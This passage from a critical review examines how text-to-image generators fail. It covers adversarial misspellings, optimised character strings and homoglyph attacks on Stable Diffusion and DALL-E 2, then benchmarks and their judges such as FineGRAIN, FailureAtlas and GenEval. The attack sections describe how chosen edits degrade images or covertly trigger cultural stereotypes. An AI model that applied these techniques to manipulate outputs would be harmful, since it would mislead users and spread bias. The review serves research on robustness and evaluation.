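The main experiment used 400 prompts from four sources. Three people rated how well the pictures matched the original prompt, and an attack counted as successful if the rating fell by more than one point. The figures in the table are averages over the four sources.

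| Kind of error | Example for "red" | Single-character edits per prompt | CLIP score before and after | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "rde" | 2.6 | 27.3, 21.8 | 81.4% |
| Look-alike letter | "rêd" | 2.1 | 27.3, 21.5 | 82.1% |
| Sound-alike spelling | "read" | 5.3 | 27.3, 21.6 | 81.6% |

A second version of the search, which compared the pictures' CLIP vectors directly, made fewer edits and succeeded on 70 to 84 per cent of prompts, depending on the source and the kind of error.

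The search had several tries at each prompt, so these rates don't mean that four typing errors in five ruin a picture. After ranking the words, the program tried about seven misspelled versions on average. If each version independently had a 20 per cent chance of doing harm, at least one of seven would do so 79 per cent of the time, although the real search can also keep one error and add another.

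Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary errors are much less harmful. When they misspelled the most important words by hand, many prompts still gave correct pictures. In a preliminary test on prompts written by ChatGPT, errors chosen by their better search methods lowered the CLIP score more than twice as fast as random typing errors when fewer than half the words contained errors.

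The human ratings also have some weaknesses. Gao and colleagues don't give the rating scale, so it is hard to know how serious a drop of more than one point is. They removed prompts from the total if their rating rose by more than one point, which slightly raises the success rate and hides some of the random variation. The ratings track the CLIP scores only loosely. With the second version of the search, sound-alike spellings lowered the CLIP score by only 2.1 points on average, compared with 5.8 in the table, yet the success rate was 76.8 per cent. Ratings of the error-free prompts with new seeds would have shown how much of the change in ratings was ordinary variation.

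An experiment by Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, shows the gap between chosen and random characters even more clearly. They added a five-character string to the end of a prompt, chosen to move CLIP's text vector as far as possible from the original. Finding the string doesn't require generating any pictures. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten pictures for each of 20 prompts.

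| Five characters added | Average match between picture and original prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Random | 0.271 |
| Chosen by greedy search | 0.255 |
| Chosen by gradient-based search | 0.226 |
| Chosen by genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

Zhuang and colleagues measured the match between image and prompt with a CLIP similarity score. Random characters lowered the score by 0.006, and those found by the best search lowered it by 0.074, about 12 times as much. Such strings are meaningless to a reader and unlike normal typing errors, so the result is better evidence of CLIP's weak points than of problems in everyday use. The study doesn't report how often the subject was missing, so the lower average score could come from omissions, a changed background or both.

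In one case, a string added to a prompt about a bicycle against a brick wall made Stable Diffusion draw something like the film robot WALL-E. The researchers suspected that the string worked because it put an "E" after "wall". They tested this by adding "E" or "WALLE" to the prompt instead, which gave scores of 0.297 and 0.291, close to the original prompt's 0.293. The chosen string lowered the score to 0.217, so the added "E" alone does not seem to explain its effect.

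Zhuang and colleagues blame the text encoder, but Gao and colleagues argue that misspellings can also disrupt the later image-generation stage. Gao's team compared a search that pushed the text vectors apart with one that pushed the pictures away from the prompt while keeping the text vectors similar. For a given change in the text vector, the search guided by pictures did more damage. The encoder could still be at fault, because the team measured text similarity using CLIP's single vector for the whole prompt. A misspelling can leave that vector nearly unchanged while altering the token vectors that Stable Diffusion uses.

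Gao and colleagues also ran their attack on DALL-E 2, but they give only example pictures, not a failure rate. To measure how much typing errors matter to users, researchers would have to draw errors at random, ideally at the rates people make them, and count the failures. *ProTIP* (2024) moves in this direction by treating errors as random human slips and seeking statistical guarantees about their effects.

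### Letters from other alphabets

Homoglyphs are letters that look the same but are different characters to a computer. For example, the Latin A, the Greek Α and the Cyrillic А have separate codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) put homoglyphs into unimportant words, where they are least likely to change the meaning.

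Replacing the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a similar-looking Korean, Indian or Arabic character led DALL-E 2 to produce pictures that nearly all showed faces, clothes or jewellery stereotypical of the matching culture. A Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the cities resembled Athens.

An actress in Korean dress is a correct picture for "A photo of an actress", so a judge who scored each picture separately would find nothing wrong. The fault appears only across many pictures, when an invisible change to the prompt narrows the range of people the generator draws.

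To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Struppek and colleagues wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, such as food and clothing. Each had an empty place where an adjective could go, as in "A small # town". They left the place empty or filled it with a single look-alike character, using the same seeds for both. CLIP then compared the pictures with a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town":

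relative bias = average of (S_with − S_without) / S_without

Here S_with and S_without are the similarity scores with and without the added character. If the character raises the score from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25 per cent.

The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings. A Korean character and a letter used in African languages strongly affected images of people, an Arabic character affected all three groups of prompts, and a Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect. This experiment added each letter as a separate word, so a letter hidden inside an ordinary word, as in the "actress" example, could have a larger or smaller effect.

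DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion sometimes responded differently to the same letter. For ọ, an "o" with a dot below that occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, DALL-E 2 drew Vietnamese features and Stable Diffusion drew African ones. Both systems were sensitive to the letter, but its effect on one could not be predicted from its effect on the other.

There is good evidence that the effect comes from the text encoder. CLIP places characters from different scripts in different regions of its vector space. Struppek and colleagues calculated the difference between the vectors for Latin characters and Korean or Arabic ones, then added it to the vector for a prompt written entirely in Latin letters. The pictures shifted towards the corresponding culture even though the prompt had not changed.

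The researchers also tested whether CLIP associates characters from five scripts with words for the matching culture, and found that it did for all five, with differences of 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association. A multilingual encoder is therefore a promising remedy, but they tested only its text vectors and did not generate pictures with it.

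Their own remedy was to retrain a copy of the encoder. If E is the original encoder, E′ the copy, z a prompt and z_h the same prompt with a look-alike letter, the training minimises

−cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ_h cos(E(z), E′(z_h))

averaged over many prompts. The first term keeps the copy's vectors for normal prompts close to the originals. The sum teaches the copy to give a prompt with a look-alike letter the vector that the original encoder gives to the normal spelling. After 500 training steps, the copy removed nearly all the measured bias for the five characters, and picture quality hardly changed (an FID of 17.22, compared with 17.05).

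This repair worked much better than the replacement encoder for negation, which barely raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy. A likely reason is that the picture-forming network could already draw from the vectors for normal spelling, but may never have learned to draw the right picture for a negated prompt from any vector.

Struppek and colleagues warn that a dishonest prompt-writing tool could insert look-alike letters to produce racist stereotypes without the user noticing. They also suggest that users could add a letter from their own script to counter the generators' tendency to draw Western scenes by default. The effect of these letters can weaken or disappear in longer prompts, or when the prompt names a specific person or feature.

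### Invented words and default images

A generator produces an image even when it doesn't recognise any word in the prompt. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis claimed that some nonsense phrases had stable meanings in DALL-E 2. Their best-known example, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced birds. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues report that such phrases often gave consistent results alone and sometimes in combination with other words.

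Familiar word fragments could explain the consistency without a private vocabulary. "Apoploe" shares its first letters with Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family, and also contains the beginning of Ploceidae, the weaver family. If the tokenizer splits the phrase into fragments that also occur in such names, CLIP may link it with birds. Made-up words can also be constructed to steer a generator, which fits the idea that familiar fragments carry some meaning. Struppek and colleagues credit the philosopher Raphaël Millière with the first methods for doing this.

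Simonen and colleagues found a different reason for consistent pictures, which is that a generator can return similar "default images" for unrelated prompts. They tested only Midjourney, with 130 short prompts that they expected it not to recognise. These included invented names, web addresses, misspellings such as "tractoajrte", and words from Finnish and Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. Midjourney 6.1 produced four pictures for each prompt. Two of the researchers grouped the 520 pictures by eye and found ten recurring images. One, named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

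Birds were a common motif in Midjourney's default images, so getting a bird from a nonsense phrase is weak evidence that the phrase means "bird". DALL-E 2 may have had different defaults, but a proper test of the DALL-E 2 claim would still have to check whether many other nonsense phrases also produce birds.

The starting noise explains part of the similarity between Midjourney's pictures. Simonen and colleagues used one fixed seed for all 130 prompts. When they changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs. When the text provides little guidance, pictures that start from the same noise are likely to resemble each other. Users of DALL-E 2 could not set the seed, so a shared seed probably doesn't explain the birds.

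To look for default images in everyday use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 pictures from Midjourney's public channels, all made from prompts of 25 characters or fewer. A program grouped similar pictures by their CLIP vectors, then discarded groups whose prompts shared words or had similar meanings. It kept 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, just under 5 per cent of the total. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared among them. The researchers attribute this to most users having random seeds.

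The 5 per cent does not estimate how often Midjourney fails to recognise a prompt, because the sample left out all longer prompts and three pictures were enough to form a group. Also, more than half of the prompts were in languages other than English, according to an automatic language detector. The program that compared the prompts' meanings may have treated words for the same thing in two languages as unrelated, which would cause correct pictures of the same subject to be counted as default images.

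Default images also depend on the version of Midjourney. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar images for the same prompt, while 5.1 and 5.2 produced more surreal ones with related motifs. Because Midjourney is a closed service, Simonen and colleagues cannot rule out that it rewrites prompts or does something else that contributes to the effect.

In a longer prompt, the familiar words usually determine the picture and an unknown word has little effect. The researchers used this to simulate a missing subject. They took a prompt for a woman in a white dress with a black raven on her head, replaced "raven" with an invented word, and showed the resulting picture to 48 people alongside the original prompt. Satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 7, slightly higher than the 4.6 for a different picture that matched its prompt. When an invented word replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt,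 satisfaction was only 2.6. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a requested object is present.

A generator may not recognise a word that is common among the people who use it. Williams and colleagues, cited by Simonen and colleagues, found that small changes to a prompt, including a change of dialect, can bring out biases in the pictures. Default images could help identify such gaps in vocabulary and complement broader tests such as *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM, 2023), which rated 26 generators on twelve aspects, including robustness.

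### Misspellings that belong in the picture

Sometimes the user wants the misspelling. If a prompt asks for a shop sign that reads "Fresh bred", the generator should draw those letters, but if someone mistypes "a loaf of bred", it should still draw a loaf. A system that silently corrects spelling will handle the loaf well but put the wrong word on the sign.

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026), in *Imag-Eval*, tested how well generators draw text as part of a benchmark of 1,140 prompts. They measured mistakes with the word error rate:

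error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words requested

If a sign should read "Yellow airplane" and instead reads "Yellow aiplane now", one word is misspelled and one is extra, so the rate is two errors divided by two intended words, or 1. A generator that adds a lot of text can score far above 1.

Some generators were poor at lettering in general. On prompts that combined every skill in the benchmark, the error rate was 0.29 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and 0.49 for Z-Image Turbo, but 2.46 for FLUX.1, 4.25 for DALL-E 3 and 5.55 for Stable Diffusion XL. When a generator makes several errors for each word requested, its failure to copy a deliberate misspelling is weak evidence of how it handles misspellings.

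At most difficulty levels, the text in the images differed more from the requested text when the prompts contained typing errors. In 30 per cent of cases, the generators made spelling errors other than the ones specified. The word error rate does not measure how close the spelling was, because it counts a word with one wrong letter the same as a completely different word.

The benchmark's prompts also seem to mix deliberate misspellings with accidental ones. One published picture, by DALL-E 3, includes a misspelling that the prompt required. Another prompt asks for a "yellow airplaine" and a sign with the correctly spelled words "Yellow airplane". The annotator gave Z-Image Turbo's picture full marks for colour, size and position, but recorded the sign as "Yellow aiplane". The error in the prompt may have affected the lettering, or the generator may have misspelled the sign anyway. Mohamed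 Serouis and Jaramillo Duque used a single seed for the whole benchmark, so repeating the prompt with and without the misspelling on other seeds would be the obvious way to find out.

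## Building catalogues of failures: FineGRAIN, FailureAtlas and GenEval

Most of the experiments so far started from one kind of edit, such as a misspelling or a change of word order, and looked for the errors it caused. Researchers building a catalogue of failures instead start by listing things that generators draw badly, such as hands, numbers or lettering, and test many prompts of each type. The cases can come from users' complaints, from a program that searches combinations of words, or from sentence templates, and which source is used affects what the failure rates mean.

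### Twenty-seven types of complaint

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) sorted users' complaints about image generators into 27 types of failure. The list shares negation, number and spatial relations with MultiMon's 14 patterns, and adds anatomy, lettering, physics and artistic style. For each type, they wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke that failure. Five open generators each produced about one picture per prompt, over 3,750 in total, and a person marked every picture as right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of right pictures for ten of the types and the average for all 27.

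| Type of failure | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.5 Medium | 3 Medium | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour given to the wrong object | 93 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Shape given to the wrong object | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Texture given to the wrong object | 43 | 63 | 53 | 37 | 23 |
| Spatial relations | 50 | 23 | 17 | 23 | 10 |
| Human bodies in motion | 79 | 48 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 | 18 | 46 |
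| Reverse of the usual relation | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blended styles | 5 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Number of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 27 types | 51 | 40 | 31 | 24 | 21 |

FLUX.1's overall lead is too large to be due to chance. Single rows are less certain, because each percentage comes from at most 30 pictures. Stable Diffusion XL, the weakest generator overall, got 13 of 28 negated prompts right and FLUX.1 got 7, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six (p ≈ 0.16).

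The percentages also suggest that the generators were not always tested on the same prompts. On cause and effect, FLUX.1's 44.83 per cent fits 13 pictures out of 29, while Stable Diffusion 3.5's 36.84 per cent fits 7 out of 19. Hayes and colleagues don't explain the missing pictures. If they came from the harder prompts, the comparison favours the generators with no pictures for those prompts.

Older and newer generators differ most clearly on colour. Four of the five generators got at least 93 per cent of colour prompts right, a typical one being a red sheep driving a white car, against 40 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL. Shape and texture were much harder for all of them, so a generator that no longer swaps colours may still give the wrong object a circular outline.

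The prompts for reversed relations include "a unicorn riding a man on the moon", and no generator got more than 7 per cent of them right. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 also did worse on reversed scenes. But the set lacks the ordinary version, a man riding a unicorn, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the reversal and how much from the difficulty of drawing one creature on another.

### How length and number change the score

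Hayes and colleagues varied the difficulty of the prompts in steps for two types of failure. In one test, they changed the length of the text that had to appear in the picture, apparently using 25 prompts for each length.

| Generator | 3 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 92% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1 | 84% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
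| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 52% | 13.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable because longer text gives the generator more chances to make a mistake. If FLUX.1 were equally likely to get each token right, independently of the others, its 84 per cent on three tokens would imply about 56 per cent on ten and 31 per cent on twenty. The measured rates are only 40 and 4 per cent, so each token seems to become harder to draw as the text grows.

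The other test varied the number of objects. FLUX.1's success rate fell from 65.5 per cent with one object to 10.3 per cent with two and 3.4 per cent with three. "One object" probably means one kind of object in a stated number, because Stable Diffusion XL scored only 13.8 per cent with one object and it has no trouble drawing a single object. A published prompt asking for exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas on a circular plate would then count as two.

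These results show that the generators can draw short signs and small groups, so the zeros in the main table mean that the prompts in those two categories were too hard for all five. An average over 27 types also depends on how hard the writers made each type. FLUX.1's score of 51 per cent comes from prompts written to make generators fail, so it is a poor guide to how often the model fails in everyday use.

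### Adding attributes to 758 objects

Hand-written prompts often combine several requirements, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the shortest description that a generator gets wrong. Their program, FailureAtlas, draws on 758 things (such as "dog", "screwdriver" and "badminton") and 437 attributes (such as colours, materials, actions and kinds of weather). The researchers got many of these words from a language model and others from existing sets of captions and test prompts.

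The program arranges the combinations as a tree. The first layer holds the objects alone, the second adds one attribute to each, and the third adds two. A language model rules out implausible pairs, and no prompt can combine two attributes from the same category, such as "big" and "small". That leaves about 7.36 million prompts.

FailureAtlas generates 25 pictures for each prompt it tests. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then answers multiple-choice questions about the object and each attribute, choosing between the intended answer, up to five similar alternatives, "Others" and "Can not answer". If fewer than 80 per cent of the answers match the prompt, the combination of object and attributes counts as an error slice. Machine-learning researchers use "slice" for a group of cases that share a description, such as all the pictures a generator might draw for "wooden table".

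Testing millions of prompts with 25 pictures each would take too long, so Chen and colleagues used two shortcuts. The first is a pruning rule. If "dog" fails, the program skips "jumping dog" and every other prompt that builds on "dog", on the assumption that extra attributes only make a prompt harder. The researchers acknowledge exceptions, such as "a red strawberry", which can be easier than "a strawberry" because it is less ambiguous. They call such cases uncommon but give no count, and the program can't find them because it skips those prompts.

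The second shortcut, the prioritiser, is a small network that predicts an untested prompt's success rate from its words. If a generator can't draw a person jumping, for example, it will probably also fail on a person running. The program tests the prompts with the lowest predicted success rates first and retrains the network after every 10,000 prompts. In the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program found 10,000 error slices after testing about 12,500 prompts. Since 44 per cent of the prompts in that layer failed, random testing would have needed nearly 23,000 prompts to find as many.

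### What 247,000 error slices count

| Layer | Stable Diffusion 1.5: slices, prompts tested | Share | SDXL Turbo: slices, prompts tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 of 758 | 21% | 91 of 758 | 12% |
| One attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 | 84% | 108,111 of 150,170 | 72% |
| Two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 | 44% | 331,740 of 889,487 | 37% |
| Total | 247,430 of 439,467 | 56% | 439,942 of 1,040,415 | 42% |

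SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates an image in a single step, has many more error slices than Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though it did better in every layer. The pruning rule causes this. SDXL Turbo passed about 42,000 of the prompts with one attribute and Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 21,000, so the search had about twice as many prompts to continue from. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to compare the totals.

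FailureAtlas counts each failing combination of object and attribute separately, so its totals don't show how many different kinds of failure there are. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, an object that passed the first layer of tests went on to fail with 190 attributes on average. A person might describe many of those failures in one phrase, such as "can't change the material of furniture".

A prompt can count as a slice even if it sometimes succeeds. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, gave a clock and its background the right colours 57 per cent of the time. Chance can also put a prompt on the wrong side of the 80 per cent line. If a generator draws an object correctly 85 per cent of the time, a test of 25 pictures will put it below the line about one time in six.

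Chen and colleagues justify using 25 pictures by showing that adding more changes the success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points on average. But a 26th picture can change the rate by at most about four percentage points, so the rate will level off whether or not the estimate is accurate. For a true rate of 80 per cent, the standard error with 25 pictures is eight percentage points.

The appendix defines the success rate as the share of correct answers, which is more lenient than the share of correct pictures. A picture of an object with two attributes has three answers, so a generator that gets one attribute wrong in half its pictures would score 83 per cent and pass. This may partly explain why the share of slices drops from 84 to 44 per cent between the second and third layers. Pruning may also contribute, since the third layer builds only on prompts that passed.

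Despite these limits, FailureAtlas compares prompts with slightly longer versions of themselves, which the hand-written prompts don't allow. Every slice in the second and third layers adds one attribute to a shorter prompt that had passed, and the program used 25 pictures for each. The published totals don't show how far the success rate fell. By the first layer's standard, a drop from 20 correct answers out of 25 to 19 would be enough to count as a failure.

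Some examples come close to changing a single word in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often draws a red tomato when asked for a pink one, but it can draw a purple tomato. FLUX.1 often fails to make a camera grey but succeeds with other colours. SDXL Turbo draws a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter. In each case, the generator can draw the object but seems to default to a more familiar version of it.

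To look for a cause, Chen and colleagues counted how often the words for each slice appear in a sample of one million captions from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. On average, objects and attributes with low success rates were rarer in the captions. This is only a correlation, and rare things may be harder to draw for other reasons. "Badminton" and "sensor" failed despite being fairly common. Chen and colleagues caution that adding more data might not fix a slice.

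### Templates and an object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is the most widely used and the simplest of the three catalogues. It fills six sentence templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions to make 553 prompts. The objects come from the 80 classes in MS-COCO, a collection of photographs, because the best object detectors had been trained on it. Each generator produces four images per prompt.

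A detector finds the objects in each picture and outlines them. For prompts about numbers, a program counts the outlines, and for prompts about position, it compares their centres. For colours, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose the colour. A picture is correct only if it meets every demand in the prompt, and the table shows the percentage of correct pictures.

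| Template | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Two objects | 38 | 51 | 74 | 74 |
| Two to four of one object | 35 | 44 | 39 | 66 |
| One coloured object | 76 | 85 | 85 | 81 |
| Two objects in a stated position | 4 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Two objects in different colours | 6 | 17 | 23 | 35 |
| Average | 43 | 50 | 55 | 61 |

The first two rows compare prompts for one object, such as "a photo of a bat", with prompts for two, such as "a photo of a bat and a ball", using about a hundred prompts of each kind. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a single object correctly 97 per cent of the time. If the second object had no effect on the first, both should appear in about 94 per cent of pictures, but they appeared in only 38 per cent. Adding a second object therefore lowers accuracy sharply on average, even when nobody has chosen that object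 to cause a failure. This makes the ATM attack's 91.1 per cent success rate less surprising, since many of its short prompts add a second object this way.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested three sizes of DeepFloyd that share the same T5 text encoder. The largest drew both objects in 74 per cent of pictures and the smallest in 53 per cent. When the prompt gave each object its own colour, the figures were 35 and 14 per cent. Earlier comparisons between DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion could not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the rest of the system. Because the encoder stayed the same here, a larger picture-forming network must be enough to reduce both omissions and binding errors. A larger network didn't help with positions, where the scores were 10, 15 and 13 per cent from smallest to largest.

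The detailed output also showed that when the largest DeepFloyd model drew both objects, it tended to put the one mentioned first on the left, regardless of the position the prompt specified. Swapping the two nouns could therefore make a prompt about left and right succeed or fail without any change in the generator's ability to interpret it.

### Why GenEval's scores fell behind

GenEval became a standard test for new generators, and many papers reported gains of two or three points on it. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the original test's scores still matched human judgement. They generated one picture per prompt with each of eight generators, repeated this with expanded prompts for six of them, and collected 23,226 judgements, three for each picture.

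People judged far more pictures correct than the detector did, and the gap was widest for the best generators. They accepted 93.1 per cent of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while GenEval gave it a score of 75.4 per cent. With expanded prompts, people accepted 96.7 per cent. When the leading generators score this high, a test can no longer be used to distinguish between them, a condition researchers call saturation.

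Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap benchmark drift, and argue that new generators produce pictures unlike the photographs used to train the detector. Those MS-COCO photographs usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people, and the detector missed a table that Bagel, a newer generator, had drawn differently. When Bagel correctly placed a toothbrush above a bus, the detector mistook the toothbrush for a bird.

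These examples are convincing, but a growing gap doesn't require the detector to get worse. Suppose that it rejects a share f of correct pictures and accepts a share g of wrong ones. If people accept a share h, then

GenEval score = (1 − f) · h + g · (1 − h)

In the original study, GenEval agreed with people on 83 per cent of pictures. Setting both f and g to 17 per cent gives the last column of this table.

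| Generator | Accepted by people | GenEval score | Score with constant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.1 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 77.0 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |

The simple formula comes within four points of every score. The detector rejects some correct pictures and accepts some wrong ones. These errors roughly cancel out for a weak generator, but a strong one produces few wrong pictures to accept, so its score is too low. Much of the drift could therefore be an error that was there from the beginning. The original study's figures support this, since its annotators gave DeepFloyd 72 per cent and GenEval gave it 61.

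People rated Gemini slightly above Qwen-Image and well above Bagel, but GenEval put it below both. Errors that affected all three generators equally can't explain this difference, so the detector must have made more errors on Gemini's pictures. A researcher who relied on the automatic score would have ranked these generators in the wrong order.

An audit in *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for making generators follow complex prompts, found the same problem. GenEval had rejected 227 of the method's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 (83.7 per cent) correct. A high share of wrong rejections is expected when most pictures are correct. If a generator gets 95 per cent of its pictures right, a detector with the constant error rates above would be wrong in about 80 per cent of its rejections. The audit checked only rejected pictures, so it could not find wrong ones that GenEval had accepted.

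### Harder prompts and one question per detail

GenEval 2 replaces both the prompts and the detector. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, numbers or relations. "Two metal toys" has three, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. Half of the 40 objects come from outside MS-COCO. The prompts also include verbs such as "chasing" and numbers up to seven.

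People checked each atom separately in a study of what appear to be 400 of these prompts. The table gives their results for the original, unexpanded prompts.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Numbers | Positions | Verbs | Whole prompt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 42% | 29% | 16% | 29% | 4.3% |
| FLUX.1 | 88% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 44% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 71% | 26.8% |
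| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99% | 91% | 70% | 70% | 87% | 31.0% |

By 2025, the best generators, Gemini and Qwen-Image, almost never left out an object on prompts like these. Their mistakes were in the number and position of objects. With expanded prompts, Qwen-Image's score rose to 35.8 per cent, the highest in the study. Later benchmarks such as *GenOlympiad* (2026) again test the limits of current generators.

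Gemini got 58 per cent of the three-atom prompts right and 4 per cent of the ten-atom prompts. As with longer lettering, part of this drop occurs because each added atom is one more detail to get wrong, so even a small addition can make a prompt fail. Gemini drew 84.4 per cent of all atoms correctly. If each atom succeeded or failed independently, Gemini would get about 60 per cent of three-atom prompts right, 43 per cent of five-atom prompts and 18 per cent of ten-atom prompts. It scored 42 per cent with five atoms, close to this estimate, and fell well below the estimate only on the longest prompts.

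The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, puts one question about each atom to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and records the probability p that the model gives to the right answer. It combines the N probabilities in two ways:

atom score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

prompt score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

For the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", FLUX.1 produced a picture with both numbers wrong and the other five atoms right. The atom score was 0.71, but the prompt score was 0.01 because it is a product of probabilities, and a single value near zero makes the product small.

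Kamath and colleagues tested the method using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Soft-TIFA's prompt score reached 94.5 per cent, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore, an older method that asks a model whether the picture shows the whole prompt. VQAScore also became less accurate on generators released after the model it used as a judge, while Soft-TIFA's accuracy dropped less. This is stronger evidence of drift than GenEval's scores, because a higher share of correct pictures doesn't by itself change AUROC.

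A good AUROC doesn't mean that the score is the percentage of correct pictures. Gemini scored 44.6 on Soft-TIFA but 31.0 when people judged its pictures, a gap of 13.6 points in the opposite direction from GenEval's. If a picture has nine atoms right and the judge gives the tenth a probability of 0.1, the prompt score is about 0.79, but a person would mark the picture wrong.

### Where automatic judges disagree with people

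| Judge | What it judged | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval's detector and CLIP | All six templates, in 2023 | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL in FailureAtlas | Objects | 4% |
| Qwen2-VL in FailureAtlas | Attributes | 16% in the main text, 14% in the appendix |
| FineGRAIN's judge | Average over types of failure | 32.6% |
| FineGRAIN's judge | Surreal scenes | Over 50% |
| VQAScore, on FineGRAIN's pictures | Average over types of failure | 42.3% |
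| VQAScore, on FineGRAIN's pictures | Colours of objects | 16% |
| VQAScore, on FineGRAIN's pictures | Short and long text | Over 70% |

Pairs of annotators in the original GenEval study disagreed with each other 12 per cent of the time, so the detector's 17 per cent was close to the best anyone could expect. On pictures where all the annotators agreed, the detector was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

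FineGRAIN's judge works in three steps. A language model turns the prompt into questions such as "How many dogs are in this image?", a vision-language model answers them, and the language model compares the answers with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that showing the prompt to the vision-language model made it worse at detecting some types of failure, because it became more likely to confirm what the prompt described. The vision-language model also overlooked distorted bodies or explained them as optical illusions.

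The disagreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many pictures were right. VQAScore agreed with people on 84 per cent of colour prompts, but people accepted 84 per cent of those pictures, so a judge that accepted every picture would have done equally well. It would also have disagreed with people on about 69 per cent of short texts and on every long text. VQAScore's results are close to these, which suggests that it accepted nearly every picture.

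Across all 27 prompt types, FineGRAIN's judge agreed with people 67.4 per cent of the time. People rejected about two pictures in three, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 67 per cent of the time. Hayes and colleagues say that the judge performs almost as well as people on numbers and long text, but every generator failed on every prompt of those types, so rejecting everything would have been right each time.

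That comparison may be unfair to it, because Hayes and colleagues say they measured agreement only on prompts where at least one generator succeeded and one failed. But this rule would have removed all the long-text and number prompts, and they report results for both. In an appendix, they give an accuracy of 76.5 per cent for the same vision-language model on 750 prompts, but don't explain the difference.

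Ghosh and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about zero for GenEval on single objects, which means agreement was no better than chance. The kappa was this low because nearly all the pictures were correct, so there were almost no errors to detect.

In GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA and people disagreed most on verbs. Averaged over the four newest generators, verbs scored 31.4 with Soft-TIFA and 65.0 with people. A study of "a cat chasing a dog" that used Soft-TIFA would therefore report about twice as many failures as one that asked people. For FailureAtlas, Qwen2-VL's errors on attributes matter more than the average suggests. If Qwen2-VL can't recognise a particular material or kind of lighting, every combination that includes it may count as an error slice, however well the generator draws it.

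### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Benchmarks can use the same category label for very different prompts. Human judges gave FLUX.1 0 per cent on number in FineGRAIN and 56 per cent in GenEval 2. FineGRAIN's prompts may ask for several exact counts in one picture, while GenEval 2 scores each number separately. Two generators can be compared only if they receive the same prompts, word for word, and any automatic prompt expansion is either switched off or identical for both.

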